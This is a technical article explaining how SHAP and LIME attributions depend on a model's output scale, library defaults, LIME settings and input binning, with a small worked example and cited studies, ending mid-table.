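# Scale dependence of SHAP and LIME attributions and the comparison of their values across models and predictions

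## What do SHAP and LIME values measure, and in what units?

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default. Either method gives each of the model's inputs, or features, such as income, age or the number of missed payments, a number called its attribution for this prediction. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the predicted risk of default and negative if the feature lowered it.

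In their general form, SHAP and LIME need only the model's outputs on inputs they select, so they work with nearly any model. An attribution is a difference in the model's output, so it has the same units as that output. For a model that predicts house prices in dollars, the attributions are also in dollars. The units are easier to confuse for a classifier, because it usually has several outputs, each with its own units.

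### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

A classifier usually starts from a score. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products; a boosted classifier such as XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The sum can be any number, positive or negative, and it has a standard reading as log-odds, which programmers also call the margin:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

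Here p is the probability of the event, say a default, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts log-odds back to a probability. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or no. The output scale is whichever of these quantities the analyst chooses to explain, together with its units.

A very small model will serve as the running example. It has two features, x1 and x2, which are independent of each other, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. Its log-odds are 2·x1 + x2, so it can produce only four predictions:

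| x1 | x2 | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 |

The log-odds rise in steps of 1, and each step multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by about 2.72. The same steps raise the probability by 0.231, then 0.150, then 0.072.

### SHAP: a departure from the average output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Applying the rule requires the model's output when only some of the features are known, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. The usual workaround, described in the SHAP documentation for the general-purpose routine KernelExplainer, is to replace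 the missing features with their values from a background dataset, often a sample of the training records, and average the outputs.

Write v(S) for the average output when the features in the set S keep the values of the instance under explanation and the background data supply the rest. With M features in all, the attribution of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

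where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already known. The first bracket holds weights, chosen so that the result equals the average change over all the orders in which the features could become known.

Two features can be added in only two orders. For the instance (1,1), the average log-odds output is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 when neither feature is known. It is 2.5 when only x1 = 1 is known and x2 is left to the background data, 2 when only x2 = 1 is known, and 3 when both are known. Adding x1 first moves the output from 1.5 to 2.5, and adding it second moves the output from 2 to 3. The change is 1.0 in both orders, so the attribution of x1 is 1.0. The same steps give x2 an attribution of 0.5.

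The starting point of 1.5 is the baseline, the average model output over the background data. The two attributions also add up to 1.5, which is the prediction of 3 minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. It holds for every SHAP explanation on any output scale, as long as the prediction and baseline are on that scale too.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one method of this additive form has local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a feature's contribution in a second model is at least as large as in the first, whatever the other features do, its attribution in the second model must not be lower. This condition compares a difference between outputs of one model with a difference between outputs of the other.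 The comparison makes sense only if both models' outputs are already in the same units, so consistency alone does not justify comparing attributions across models.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to a feature's weight times its departure from the mean, φ(i) = w(i) · (x(i) − mean of x(i)). In the running example this gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0 and 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, as before. The 2017 paper gives the baseline as b, the model's intercept, but this satisfies local accuracy only when the weighted feature means add up to zero. In the running example the intercept is 0, and 0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 is only half the prediction of 3. The baseline has to be the average output, 1.5.

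SHAP values also depend on how v(S) averages over the unknown features, which does not matter in the running example but often does elsewhere. Lundberg and Lee define the average as conditional on the known features, so if income is known, the background values for age come from people with that income. As an approximation, they offer a simpler average that ignores this dependence. The two averages are equal when features are independent, but they can differ a good deal when features are correlated, so two analysts using the same model and output scale can get different SHAP values. The SHAP documentation for LinearExplainer, the library's routine for linear models, describes the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data".

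### LIME: the slope of a local stand-in

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a complicated model near one instance by fitting a simple model to its behaviour there.

1. Describe the instance in terms that a person can follow, as a list of ones. For a text, each one stands for a word that is present; for an image, for a patch of similar pixels.
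2. Perturb the instance many times by switching a random selection of the ones to zero, which deletes the words or greys out the patches.
3. Run the original model on each perturbed version and record its output f(z).
4. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance D from the original instance. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model g to the recorded outputs, so as to minimise the weighted sum of the squared errors (f(z) − g(z))². To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick a fixed number of features with the lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, and then fit those by least squares.
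6. Read off the surrogate's coefficients. They are the attributions.

For the running example at (1,1), switching the ones on and off produces the four records in the table. If the records have equal weights, large coefficients are not penalized, and the output being explained is the log-odds, the surrogate fits perfectly, with an intercept of 0 and coefficients of 2 and 1. Unequal weights would give the same result, because the log-odds are exactly linear and the surrogate can match all four records without error. In realistic models the fit is imperfect, so the weights matter and the surrogate's value at the instance may not equal the model's prediction, which means LIME has no general counterpart to SHAP's local accuracy.

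For the same prediction of the same model, in the same units, SHAP gives 1.0 and 0.5, and LIME gives 2 and 1. Both results are correct because they measure different quantities. The LIME coefficient is a slope, the difference in log-odds between x1 = 1 and x1 = 0. The SHAP value compares x1 = 1 with the average background record, and because half of those records already have x1 = 1, the difference is halved. The factor of two therefore depends on the background data. If 90 per cent of the background records had x1 = 1, the SHAP value of x1 would fall to 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, while the LIME coefficient would stay at 2. If the background data were the single record (0,0), SHAP would also return 2 and 1.

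The LIME and SHAP results in the running example differ because the two methods define "absent" differently. LIME sets an absent x1 to 0, while SHAP draws its value from the background data. The regression doesn't cause the difference, since Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression returns exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces the distance weights with a particular set they specify.

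### Which output the libraries explain

In practice many analysts never choose an output scale. They call a library function and take what it returns, so the defaults matter.

According to the SHAP documentation for TreeExplainer, the routine for models made of decision trees, the default output setting is "raw", which explains the combined output of the trees. This output is in log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, but is a probability for a scikit-learn random forest. An analyst who trains an XGBoost model and a random forest on the same data, and explains both with the same line of code, therefore gets two sets of values in different units, with no units labeled. Setting the option to "probability" converts the model's output to a probability before explaining it, but this works only with the version of the method that fills in absent features from background data.

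For the other SHAP routines, the units of the attributions depend on what the analyst supplies. LinearExplainer applies the weight-times-departure formula to a model's coefficients, so its attributions for a logistic regression are in log-odds. DeepExplainer, which the SHAP documentation describes as approximating SHAP values for neural networks, explains whichever network output the analyst selects, so the units depend on whether that output comes before or after the conversion to probabilities. KernelExplainer can explain any function, and if the function returns probabilities, the attributions are in units of probability.

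KernelExplainer also has a "logit" option, which reports results in log-odds for a function that returns probabilities. These results can differ from the log-odds values above because, according to the SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer still averages the probabilities and converts to log-odds afterwards. In the running example, the average probability is 0.766, which gives a baseline of 1.19 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 earlier. The attributions at (1,1) are about 1.27 and 0.54, compared with 1.0 and 0.5. Both pairs are in log-odds units and satisfy local accuracy with their own baseline.

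LIME explains classifiers on the probability scale by default. Ribeiro and colleagues define a classifier's output as the probability of a class, or a yes/no indicator, and the prediction function that a user supplies for a classifier must return probabilities, according to the LIME documentation. For tabular data, the library by default draws 5,000 perturbed samples, weights them with a kernel whose width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. It also divides continuous features into quartiles. For categorical features, it perturbs the values according to the training data and then records only whether each one equals the instance's own value.

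This coding affects both the sign and the size of a coefficient. At (1,1), "same as the instance" means x1 = 1, and the coefficient is 2. At (0,0), it means x1 = 0, and the coefficient is −2. A user would have to treat the task as a regression on log-odds and remove the ridge penalty to get exactly the 2 and 1 of the running example. The kernel could stay the same, since the fit is exact under any weights.

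The output that SHAP values explain also differs between other tools. The PiML toolbox explains a binary classifier's predicted probability, according to PiML's *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations)*. On the commercial platform DataRobot, SHAP values add up in margin space for models that use a logistic conversion, according to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*.

Users noticed this early, mostly because they saw values that seemed impossible. In the programming question *Shap library for model explanation gives values outside range of 0 to 1*, the owner of a CatBoost model (another boosted-tree classifier) asked why a case with a predicted probability of 0.82 was plotted at 1.5. The answer was that TreeExplainer explains the raw output, which fits the plotted value because log(0.82 / 0.18) is 1.52. In *SHAP values make no sense*, on the forum of the data-analysis platform KNIME, uie63112 assumed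 that attributions below −1 or above 1 meant the workflow was faulty. That would be right if the explained output were a probability, since no feature can move a probability by more than 1, but an attribution of 6 is ordinary in log-odds or dollars. The thread closed before anyone established which output the workflow had explained.

In *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier*, a user converted the log-odds baseline into a probability and found that it did not match the share of positive cases in the training data. The running example has a similar mismatch, since its baseline of 1.5 converts to 0.818 but its average probability is 0.766. Converting the average log-odds into a probability generally gives a different number from averaging the probabilities.

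The documentation has since become more explicit. The TreeExplainer page now includes a note that the explained value may differ from what the model's own prediction functions return. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list two further clarifications: version 0.51.0 (March 2026) clarified how TreeExplainer's results for binary classifiers vary by model, and version 0.52.0 (May 2026) clarified the formula for the baseline value. The defaults still differ between model types.

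### Four comparisons

People rarely look at an attribution alone. They want to know whether it is large, and that means large compared with something.

The most common comparison is between two features in one prediction. At (1,1), x1 has an attribution of 1.0 and x2 has 0.5, so x1 contributed twice as much as x2 to the difference between the prediction's log-odds and the average. Both values come from the same model, instance, baseline and output scale.

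Equal attributions for two predictions of one model do not establish that a feature was equally important to both. In log-odds, x1 has an attribution of 1.0 at both (1,1) and (1,0), where the predicted probabilities are 0.953 and 0.881.

A reader may also want to compare one feature across two models, for example to see whether age counts for more in a new credit model than in the old one. Shapley values can be computed for any type of model, but they are in each model's own units, as the XGBoost model and the random forest show. The tutorial *Explaining model predictions with Shapley values* encourages comparing a feature's influence across model types because the method applies to all of them, but that alone does not make the values comparable.

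Ribeiro and colleagues also recommend using explanations to choose between models, but their example doesn't require comparing the sizes of weights across models. They explain a text classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, and find that it relies on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. One can reject that classifier by seeing which words it relies on, without deciding whether a weight of 0.1 in one model exceeds a weight of 0.08 in another.

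The most ambitious comparison is between different features in different models, such as the claim that missed payments matter more in a bank's model of loan default than blood pressure does in a hospital's model of stroke risk. The two values are for different features, are computed with different background data and may be on different output scales.

### Two meanings of "scale-free"

It is natural to want a measure of importance that does not depend on the output scale. But "scale-free" can mean two things, and a measure can be scale-free in the weaker sense without being scale-free in the stronger one.

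A measure is unit-free if it stays the same when you multiply the model's output by a positive constant or add a constant to it, as in converting dollars to cents or Celsius to Fahrenheit. At (1,1), x1's share of the total attribution is 1.0 / 1.5, or two thirds. This share is unit-free, so it would still be two thirds if all the log-odds were ten times larger.

A measure is order-invariant if it stays the same under every strictly increasing transformation of the output, with any decision threshold transformed in the same way. Multiplying by a positive constant is one such transformation, so every order-invariant measure is also unit-free. However, a unit-free measure may not be order-invariant. Converting log-odds to probability is a strictly increasing but nonlinear transformation, and it changes the share of x1 at (1,1) from two thirds to about 0.70. The conversion can also change the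 ranking of features within one prediction. In the toy model of SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, one feature has the larger attribution in log-odds and another has the larger attribution in probability.

Facts about decisions do pass the stronger test. Suppose the decision in the running example is yes whenever the log-odds exceed 1.5. At (1,1) the decision is yes, and changing x1 from 1 to 0 lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1, which changes the decision to no. In probability, the threshold is 0.818 and the prediction falls from 0.953 to 0.731, so the decision changes in the same way. Raw SHAP and LIME values fail even the weaker test. Adding a constant to the output does not change them, but multiplying the output by ten multiplies every attribution by ten.

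## Why do the values change when the output is rescaled?

Attributions are differences between model outputs, so rescaling the output rescales them too. Replacing a model's output f with a·f + b, where a and b are constants, multiplies each SHAP value by a, while b affects only the baseline. In a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, a = 1.8 and b = 32. LIME coefficients follow the same rule under the package's default settings, but not under every setting.

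### SHAP values scale with the output

In the Shapley formula, v(S) is an average of model outputs. If every output becomes a times its old value plus b, then so does the average:

v_new(S) = a · v(S) + b

The formula uses only the change in v when feature i joins the known features:

v_new(S with i) − v_new(S) = [a · v(S with i) + b] − [a · v(S) + b] = a · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The constant b cancels, and the weights in the formula depend only on the number of features, so the new attribution is a · φ(i). The baseline is the value of v when no feature is known, so the new baseline is a times the old one, plus b. This argument doesn't require a linear model or independent features, and it holds for both ways of averaging over the unknown features.

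Suppose a model predicts a house's price in dollars as 100,000 + 2,000 × floor area in square metres + 15,000 × number of bathrooms. The average house in the background data has 100 square metres and 2 bathrooms. For a house with 130 square metres and 1 bathroom, the results are:

| | Dollars | Thousands of dollars | Dollars, with a 10,000 fee added to every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 375,000 | 375 | 385,000 |
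| Baseline | 330,000 | 330 | 340,000 |
| Attribution of floor area | +60,000 | +60 | +60,000 |
| Attribution of bathrooms | −15,000 | −15 | −15,000 |

The constant a can also be negative. The probability of "no default" is 1 − p, so a = −1 and b = 1. Explaining "no default" instead of "default" therefore reverses the sign of every attribution without changing its size.

Local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Here that difference is 45,000 in dollars, 45 in thousands of dollars and 0.045 in millions, so no fixed number can define a large attribution. A rule such as "ignore anything below 0.1" would keep both features if the price is in dollars and drop both if it is in millions.

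However, local accuracy fixes only the sum of the attributions. A house with 107.5 square metres and 1 bathroom has a predicted price of 330,000 dollars, the same as the baseline. Its attributions are +15,000 and −15,000 dollars, which add up to zero.

### LIME coefficients and the choice of penalty

LIME fits its surrogate by weighted regression. If the regression has no penalty, the coefficients have an explicit formula, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, use to analyse the default method for tables:

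coefficients = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀW y

Z has one row for each perturbed record, with a 1 for the intercept followed by the record's ones and zeros. W is a diagonal matrix of the records' weights, and y lists the model's outputs. Z and W come from the sampling and the distances, so neither depends on the outputs. The coefficients are a fixed matrix times y, so multiplying y by a multiplies them all by a. Adding b to every output raises the intercept by b and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Two runs of LIME follow this rule exactly only if they use the same random samples.

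The formula also implies that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for tabular data in the limit of many samples, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) extends it to images. LIME's explanation of a boosted classifier in log-odds is therefore the sum of its explanations of the individual trees.

The LIME package's default surrogate is a ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty equal to a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients (scikit-learn documentation, *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge*). Multiplying the outputs and the coefficients by *a* multiplies both the squared errors and the penalty by *a*². The best coefficients for the rescaled outputs are therefore *a* times the old ones.

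The penalty shrinks the coefficients by a factor that does not depend on the output's units. Suppose LIME draws 5,000 equally weighted records for the running example, with each combination of x1 and x2 equally common. Ridge regression then multiplies the unpenalized coefficients, 2 and 1, by 1,250 / (1,250 + λ), where λ is the penalty constant. With scikit-learn's default of λ = 1, the results are 1.998 and 0.999. With λ = 1,000, they are 1.11 and 0.56. In Garreau and von Luxburg's simulations, also with 5,000 samples, λ = 1 made no visible difference, while λ = 1,000 clearly shrank the coefficients. With a very narrow kernel, the same penalty shrinks the coefficients more, because most records have weights close to zero.

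A lasso with a fixed penalty fails the test. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*, the lasso minimises

(1 / 2n) × sum of squared errors + α × sum of absolute coefficients

where n is the number of records and α is the penalty constant. When the outputs and coefficients become a times larger, the squared errors grow by a² but the penalty grows only by a. Rescaling the output therefore changes the balance between them, as if the analyst had divided α by a.

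In the running example, with the same balanced records, the lasso moves each coefficient 4α closer to zero, stopping at zero. With α = 0.3 the reduction is 1.2, so the coefficients of 2 and 1 become 0.8 and 0. Computing the log-odds with base-2 instead of natural logarithms multiplies every output by 1.44. The unpenalized coefficients are then 2.89 and 1.44, and the lasso with the same α returns 1.69 and 0.24. The feature x2 now appears in the explanation, although the model and its predictions are identical.

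None of the built-in options in the LIME package has this problem. The LIME documentation lists these ways to choose which features to report:

- "Forward selection" adds one feature at a time. According to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the manual for the version in the R language, it chooses them by the quality of a ridge regression. Rescaling the output multiplies the squared errors of all the candidates by the same amount, so the same features win.
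- "Highest weights" fits a ridge regression to all the features and keeps the largest products of weight and data value. Rescaling multiplies all the products equally.
- "Lasso path" uses the lasso at many penalties and keeps a set number of features. Rescaling changes the penalty at which each feature enters, but not the order in which they enter.
- "None" keeps every feature.

The default, "auto", uses forward selection for explanations with up to six features and selects features by highest weight for longer ones. An explanation of a table row has ten features by default, so most users get the highest-weight method.

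Users can still introduce a fixed scale. The package accepts any regression model with the right interface as the surrogate, including a lasso with a fixed penalty. For images, its "min_weight" setting hides patches whose weights fall below a chosen number. The default of zero works in any units, but a cut-off such as 0.1 is in the units of the output.

### What sets the size of a LIME coefficient

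The size of a LIME coefficient depends on how LIME samples and groups the data, as well as on the output's units. Even for a linear model, the coefficient is the model's own weight times a factor set by this sampling and grouping.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) first worked this out for a simplified version of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They assumed normally distributed training data and no penalty, and measured distances between the original feature values instead of between the ones and zeros. They proved that, for a linear model, each coefficient is close to a constant times the model's slope for that feature. The constant depends on the instance, the bins and the kernel width.

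This constant can differ greatly between features. In one experiment, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, and eight other features had no effect on its output. With a kernel width of 1, LIME correctly gave the unused features coefficients near zero, but it gave x1 about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, even though the two slopes were equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared. Garreau and von Luxburg advised readers not to put much weight on the sizes of the coefficients.

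In the default version, which measures distance by counting the features that fall outside the instance's bins, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that each coefficient is

slope × average of (mean of the feature in the instance's bin − its mean in another bin)

where the average runs over the other bins. The choice of bins now determines the size. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance with the value 0.1. With LIME's usual four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The instance is in the third bin, so its coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. An instance with the value −0.1 is in the second bin, and its coefficient is −3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, both instances are in the middle bin, and both coefficients are zero. SHAP values for the same two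 instances would be 0.1 and −0.1 times the slope, since the feature's average is zero.

For nonlinear models, the kernel width matters again, even in the default version. Garreau and von Luxburg found that a feature's coefficient changed sign as the width varied when they explained a model trained on a wine dataset. They recommend large widths because these gave stable values, while very small ones pushed every coefficient towards zero. Two LIME explanations in the same output units can therefore differ in size because of their settings.

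### A support vector machine in two units

Classifiers often come with two scores that differ only by a rescaling. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and scores each instance by its signed distance from that boundary. Platt scaling converts the distance into a probability with two fitted constants, A and B:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(A · distance + B))

The log-odds of this probability are −A · distance − B. This is a rescaling with a = −A and b = −B, so every SHAP value for the log-odds is −A times the corresponding value for the distance, and B affects only the baseline. If A = −2, an attribution of 0.4 in distance becomes 0.8 in log-odds.

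Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) used this relation in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* to explain predictions of whether chemical compounds bind to a particular receptor. They could not convert attributions in distance into attributions in probability, because probability is a nonlinear function of distance. Their method leaves absent features out of the calculation instead of filling them in from background data, so its results are not SHAP values in the usual sense. The rescaling still works the same way, because multiplying every v(S) by −A multiplies every attribution by −A.

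They also trained a random forest on the same compounds, with similar accuracy (92 per cent, against 93 per cent for the support vector machine), and explained its predictions in probabilities. For correctly predicted active compounds, the attributions of the chemical features that were present added up to 11.65 on average in the support vector machine and 0.51 in the random forest. These sums can't be compared directly, because the first is in log-odds and the second is in probability. Adding in the absent features and the baseline gives the support vector machine an average log-odds of 11.65 − 1.79 − 4.61 = 5.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.995. The same sum for the random forest is 0.51 − 0.07 + 0.49 = 0.93, so both models gave these compounds a high probability of being active.

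### Binning and re-encoding the inputs

Changing the units of an input does not change its SHAP value if the model makes the same predictions. If the house-price model takes floor area in square feet instead of square metres, the weight on floor area is about 10.8 times smaller and the house's difference from the average is about 10.8 times larger, so the SHAP value of floor area is still 60,000 dollars.

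Grouping a feature's values or splitting it into several columns can change its attributions. A model might store occupation as one column of codes or as 15 yes/no columns, and an explainer that works on the 15 columns returns 15 attributions instead of one. Binning a number, such as replacing each age with the midpoint of an age band, discards information and can change the attribution.

Hwang and colleagues showed in 2025 that binning can change SHAP values even when the trained model is held fixed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested the effect of binning on both SHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest on 32,561 records from a 1994 US census extract to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The trained model then stayed fixed, and a conversion step replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to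 the model. Patel tested six versions of this step, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with the original ages and with each version of the bins. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times per person and LIME five times, because both rely on random sampling. Patel also turned off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have grouped the original ages too.

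Random sampling alone makes the attributions vary, so Patel also reran each explainer on the original ages with different random draws and measured how much the age attribution changed. This change, the noise floor, was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table gives the median shift caused by binning and its size relative to the noise floor.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP shift | Relative to noise | LIME shift | Relative to noise |
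|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59.43 | 0.0073 | 3.23 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.06 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.43 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17.02 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.89 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.38 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's shift exceeded its noise floor in all six cases, but LIME's did in only two, both with three bins. When the ratio of shift to noise floor is below 1, someone comparing two ordinary runs of LIME could not tell the effect of binning from chance. Binning could still have affected LIME in those cases, because Patel used the same random draws for the binned and unbinned explanations but different draws for the noise floor.

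The number of LIME cases above the noise floor also depends on the units. It fell from two to one when Patel divided each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions in its explanation. Comparing the raw shifts does not establish which method is more sensitive, because the SHAP values are in units of probability and the LIME coefficients are slopes per standard deviation of the feature. As shares of the total absolute attribution, KernelSHAP's shifts were 3.0 to 14.1 times larger than LIME's.

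KernelSHAP's values changed because binning changed the model's inputs. With three equal-width bins, the model receives an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. Patel proved that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model with binned ages in both the instance and the background data. This equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, because LIME samples ages on the original scale and fits a straight line to outputs that now change in steps.

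Local accuracy may explain part of the gap between the methods. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so they change when binning changes that difference, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb the change. Consistent with this, KernelSHAP's shifts were correlated with changes in the predicted probability (0.42 to 0.76, depending on the bins), while LIME's barely were. But LIME's linear fit may also smooth over the steps that binning creates, or its noise may hide a real effect, and Patel's experiment could not separate these explanations.

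Binning changed the predicted class for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of the 120 people. But for 45 to 94 per cent of the 120, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by an amount larger than 95 per cent of the noise measurements. Checking that a model's accuracy has held steady after a change in data preparation therefore does not show that its attributions are also unchanged.

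The order of the features was much more stable. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for both methods. The typical explanation kept the same three features at the top, but the importance assigned to age often changed. These results come from one feature, one dataset and one random forest, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other models.

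## What changes when a classifier is explained in probabilities instead of log-odds?

The logistic function that converts log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear, so the attributions of different features change by different factors. Some change sign, and a different feature can end up with the largest attribution.

### Why log-odds attributions cannot be converted

To explain the running example in probabilities, SHAP converts each of the four outputs to a probability first and averages afterwards. For the instance (1,1), the averages are:

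| Known features | Average log-odds | That average converted to a probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.766 |
| x1 only | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| x2 only | 2 | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| Both | 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

SHAP uses the average probabilities in the last column. Adding x1 first raises the average by 0.151, and adding it second raises it by 0.111, so its attribution is the mean of the two, 0.131. Adding x2 first raises the average by 0.076, and adding it second raises it by 0.036, so its attribution is 0.056. The attribution of x1 is therefore 2.3 times that of x2 in probabilities, compared with twice in log-odds, where the attributions were 1.0 and 0.5.

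The last two columns differ for the same reason the two baselines, 0.818 and 0.766, did not match earlier. An average probability depends on both the average log-odds and how widely the log-odds spread around that average. The log-odds attributions contain no information about that spread.

A second background dataset proves that no formula can convert log-odds attributions into probability attributions. If the features could also take the value 0.5, and the background data were a single record with both features at 0.5, the log-odds explanation at (1,1) would still have a baseline of 1.5, attributions of 1.0 and 0.5, and a prediction of 3. The probability attributions, however, would fall to 0.089 and 0.046. A conversion formula would therefore have to return different answers for the same log-odds explanation.

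People still use shortcuts to convert log-odds attributions to probabilities. One is to shrink the attributions by a common factor until they add up to the change in probability. At (1,1) this gives 0.124 and 0.062, close to the true values of 0.131 and 0.056. But this method always keeps the signs and ranking of the log-odds attributions, and the true probability attributions sometimes have different ones. Another shortcut is to multiply the log-odds attributions by the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 0.149 at the baseline of 1.5 and 0.045 at the prediction of 3, so the result depends on where the slope is measured.

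Some software documentation and applied papers do not explain how they convert SHAP values from log-odds to probabilities. According to *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module*, a documentation page for the Python explanation library Interpret-Community, the "probability" option returns log-odds values "approximately scaled to probabilities". In *Development and validation of a prediction model for infection*, Jiang, Nie and colleagues (2026) calculated SHAP values in log-odds for a model of wound infection and "converted the contributions to the probability scale" when they wanted a probability view, but their account of the SHAP analysis does not explain how. The safe procedure is to run SHAP again on a function that returns probabilities.

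LIME also has to be run again, and its settings now affect the coefficients. In log-odds, the coefficients were 2 and 1 whatever the kernel, but no linear surrogate fits the four probabilities exactly. With equal weights and no penalty, the coefficients are 0.301 and 0.151, and the surrogate gives 0.992 at (1,1), where the model gives 0.953. As the kernel narrows around (1,1), the coefficients approach 0.222 and 0.072. Changing only the kernel width therefore moves their ratio from 2.0 to 3.1.

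### A shift of the mean and a loss of uncertainty

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out the effect of switching from log-odds to probabilities for a model simple enough to have exact or nearly exact formulas. The model's log-odds are an intercept plus x1 plus x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The decision is yes when the log-odds are at least zero.

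Suppose some of the features are known. Let m be the mean of the log-odds given those features, and let s² be the variance that the unknown features leave. The average output v on each scale is then:

- log-odds: v = m
- probability: v ≈ Φ(m / √(λ + s²)), with λ = 8/π, or about 2.55
- yes/no decision: v = Φ(m / s), or simply 1 or 0 once both features are known

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probability formula is approximate because Kumar and Chandran replaced the logistic curve with a normal curve of nearly the same shape.

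The uncertainty s appears in the second and third formulas but not in the first. In log-odds, each feature's attribution is its own value, x1 or x2. On the other two scales, the attribution also depends on the other feature's value and on both variances.

The difference is easiest to see for a case in which both features are exactly at their means. With an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, the averages are:

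| Known features | Mean log-odds | Standard deviation left | Average probability | Share of yes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 2.24 | 0.642 | 0.673 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 | 0.702 | 0.841 |
| x2 only | 1 | 2 | 0.652 | 0.691 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.735 | 1 |

In log-odds both attributions are zero. In probability they are +0.071 for x1 and +0.021 for x2, and for the decision they are +0.239 and +0.089.

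Kumar and Chandran explain this by noting that learning a feature's value can shift the mean of the log-odds and also reduces the uncertainty about them. Only the shift in the mean affects an attribution in log-odds, and it is zero for a feature at its mean. The reduced uncertainty matters in probability because the curve flattens as the log-odds rise above zero. From log-odds of 1, a rise of 2 adds 0.222 to the probability, but a fall of 2 subtracts 0.462. Learning that x1 is at its mean rules out large movements in both directions, and the average probability goes up because the falls would have lowered it more than the rises would have raised it. With a negative intercept, the average probability would go down.

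In probabilities, the effect of removing the uncertainty about a feature can outweigh the effect of moving it away from its mean. If x1 is 0.2 below its mean and x2 is at its mean, the attribution of x1 is −0.2 in log-odds but about +0.031 in probability.

Several formulas in the paper's main text have λ where √λ is needed, so anyone recalculating these numbers should use the formulas in the appendix. With the misprint, x2 would get a negative attribution in the example above, contradicting the inequality printed beside it.

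Uncertainty also affects which feature comes first. Kumar and Chandran describe a bank that accepts an applicant if the log-odds are at least zero. The intercept is 0 and the applicant has x1 = x2 = 0.1. The first feature varies a great deal between applicants and the second hardly at all. Once the bank knows x1, acceptance is almost certain, because x2 is very unlikely to be low enough to reverse it. Knowing only x2 settles almost nothing. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, for instance, the attributions are:

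| Scale | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Probability | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Decision | 0.479 | 0.021 |

The features are tied in log-odds, but x1 accounts for nearly all of the decision.

### How often the scales disagree

Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases in each of several settings and counted how often two scales gave an attribution opposite signs, and how often they disagreed about which feature had the largest absolute attribution. In all the settings below, x1 has twice the standard deviation of x2.

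| Intercept | Standard deviations | Opposite sign, log-odds and probability | Different top feature, log-odds and probability | Opposite sign, probability and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
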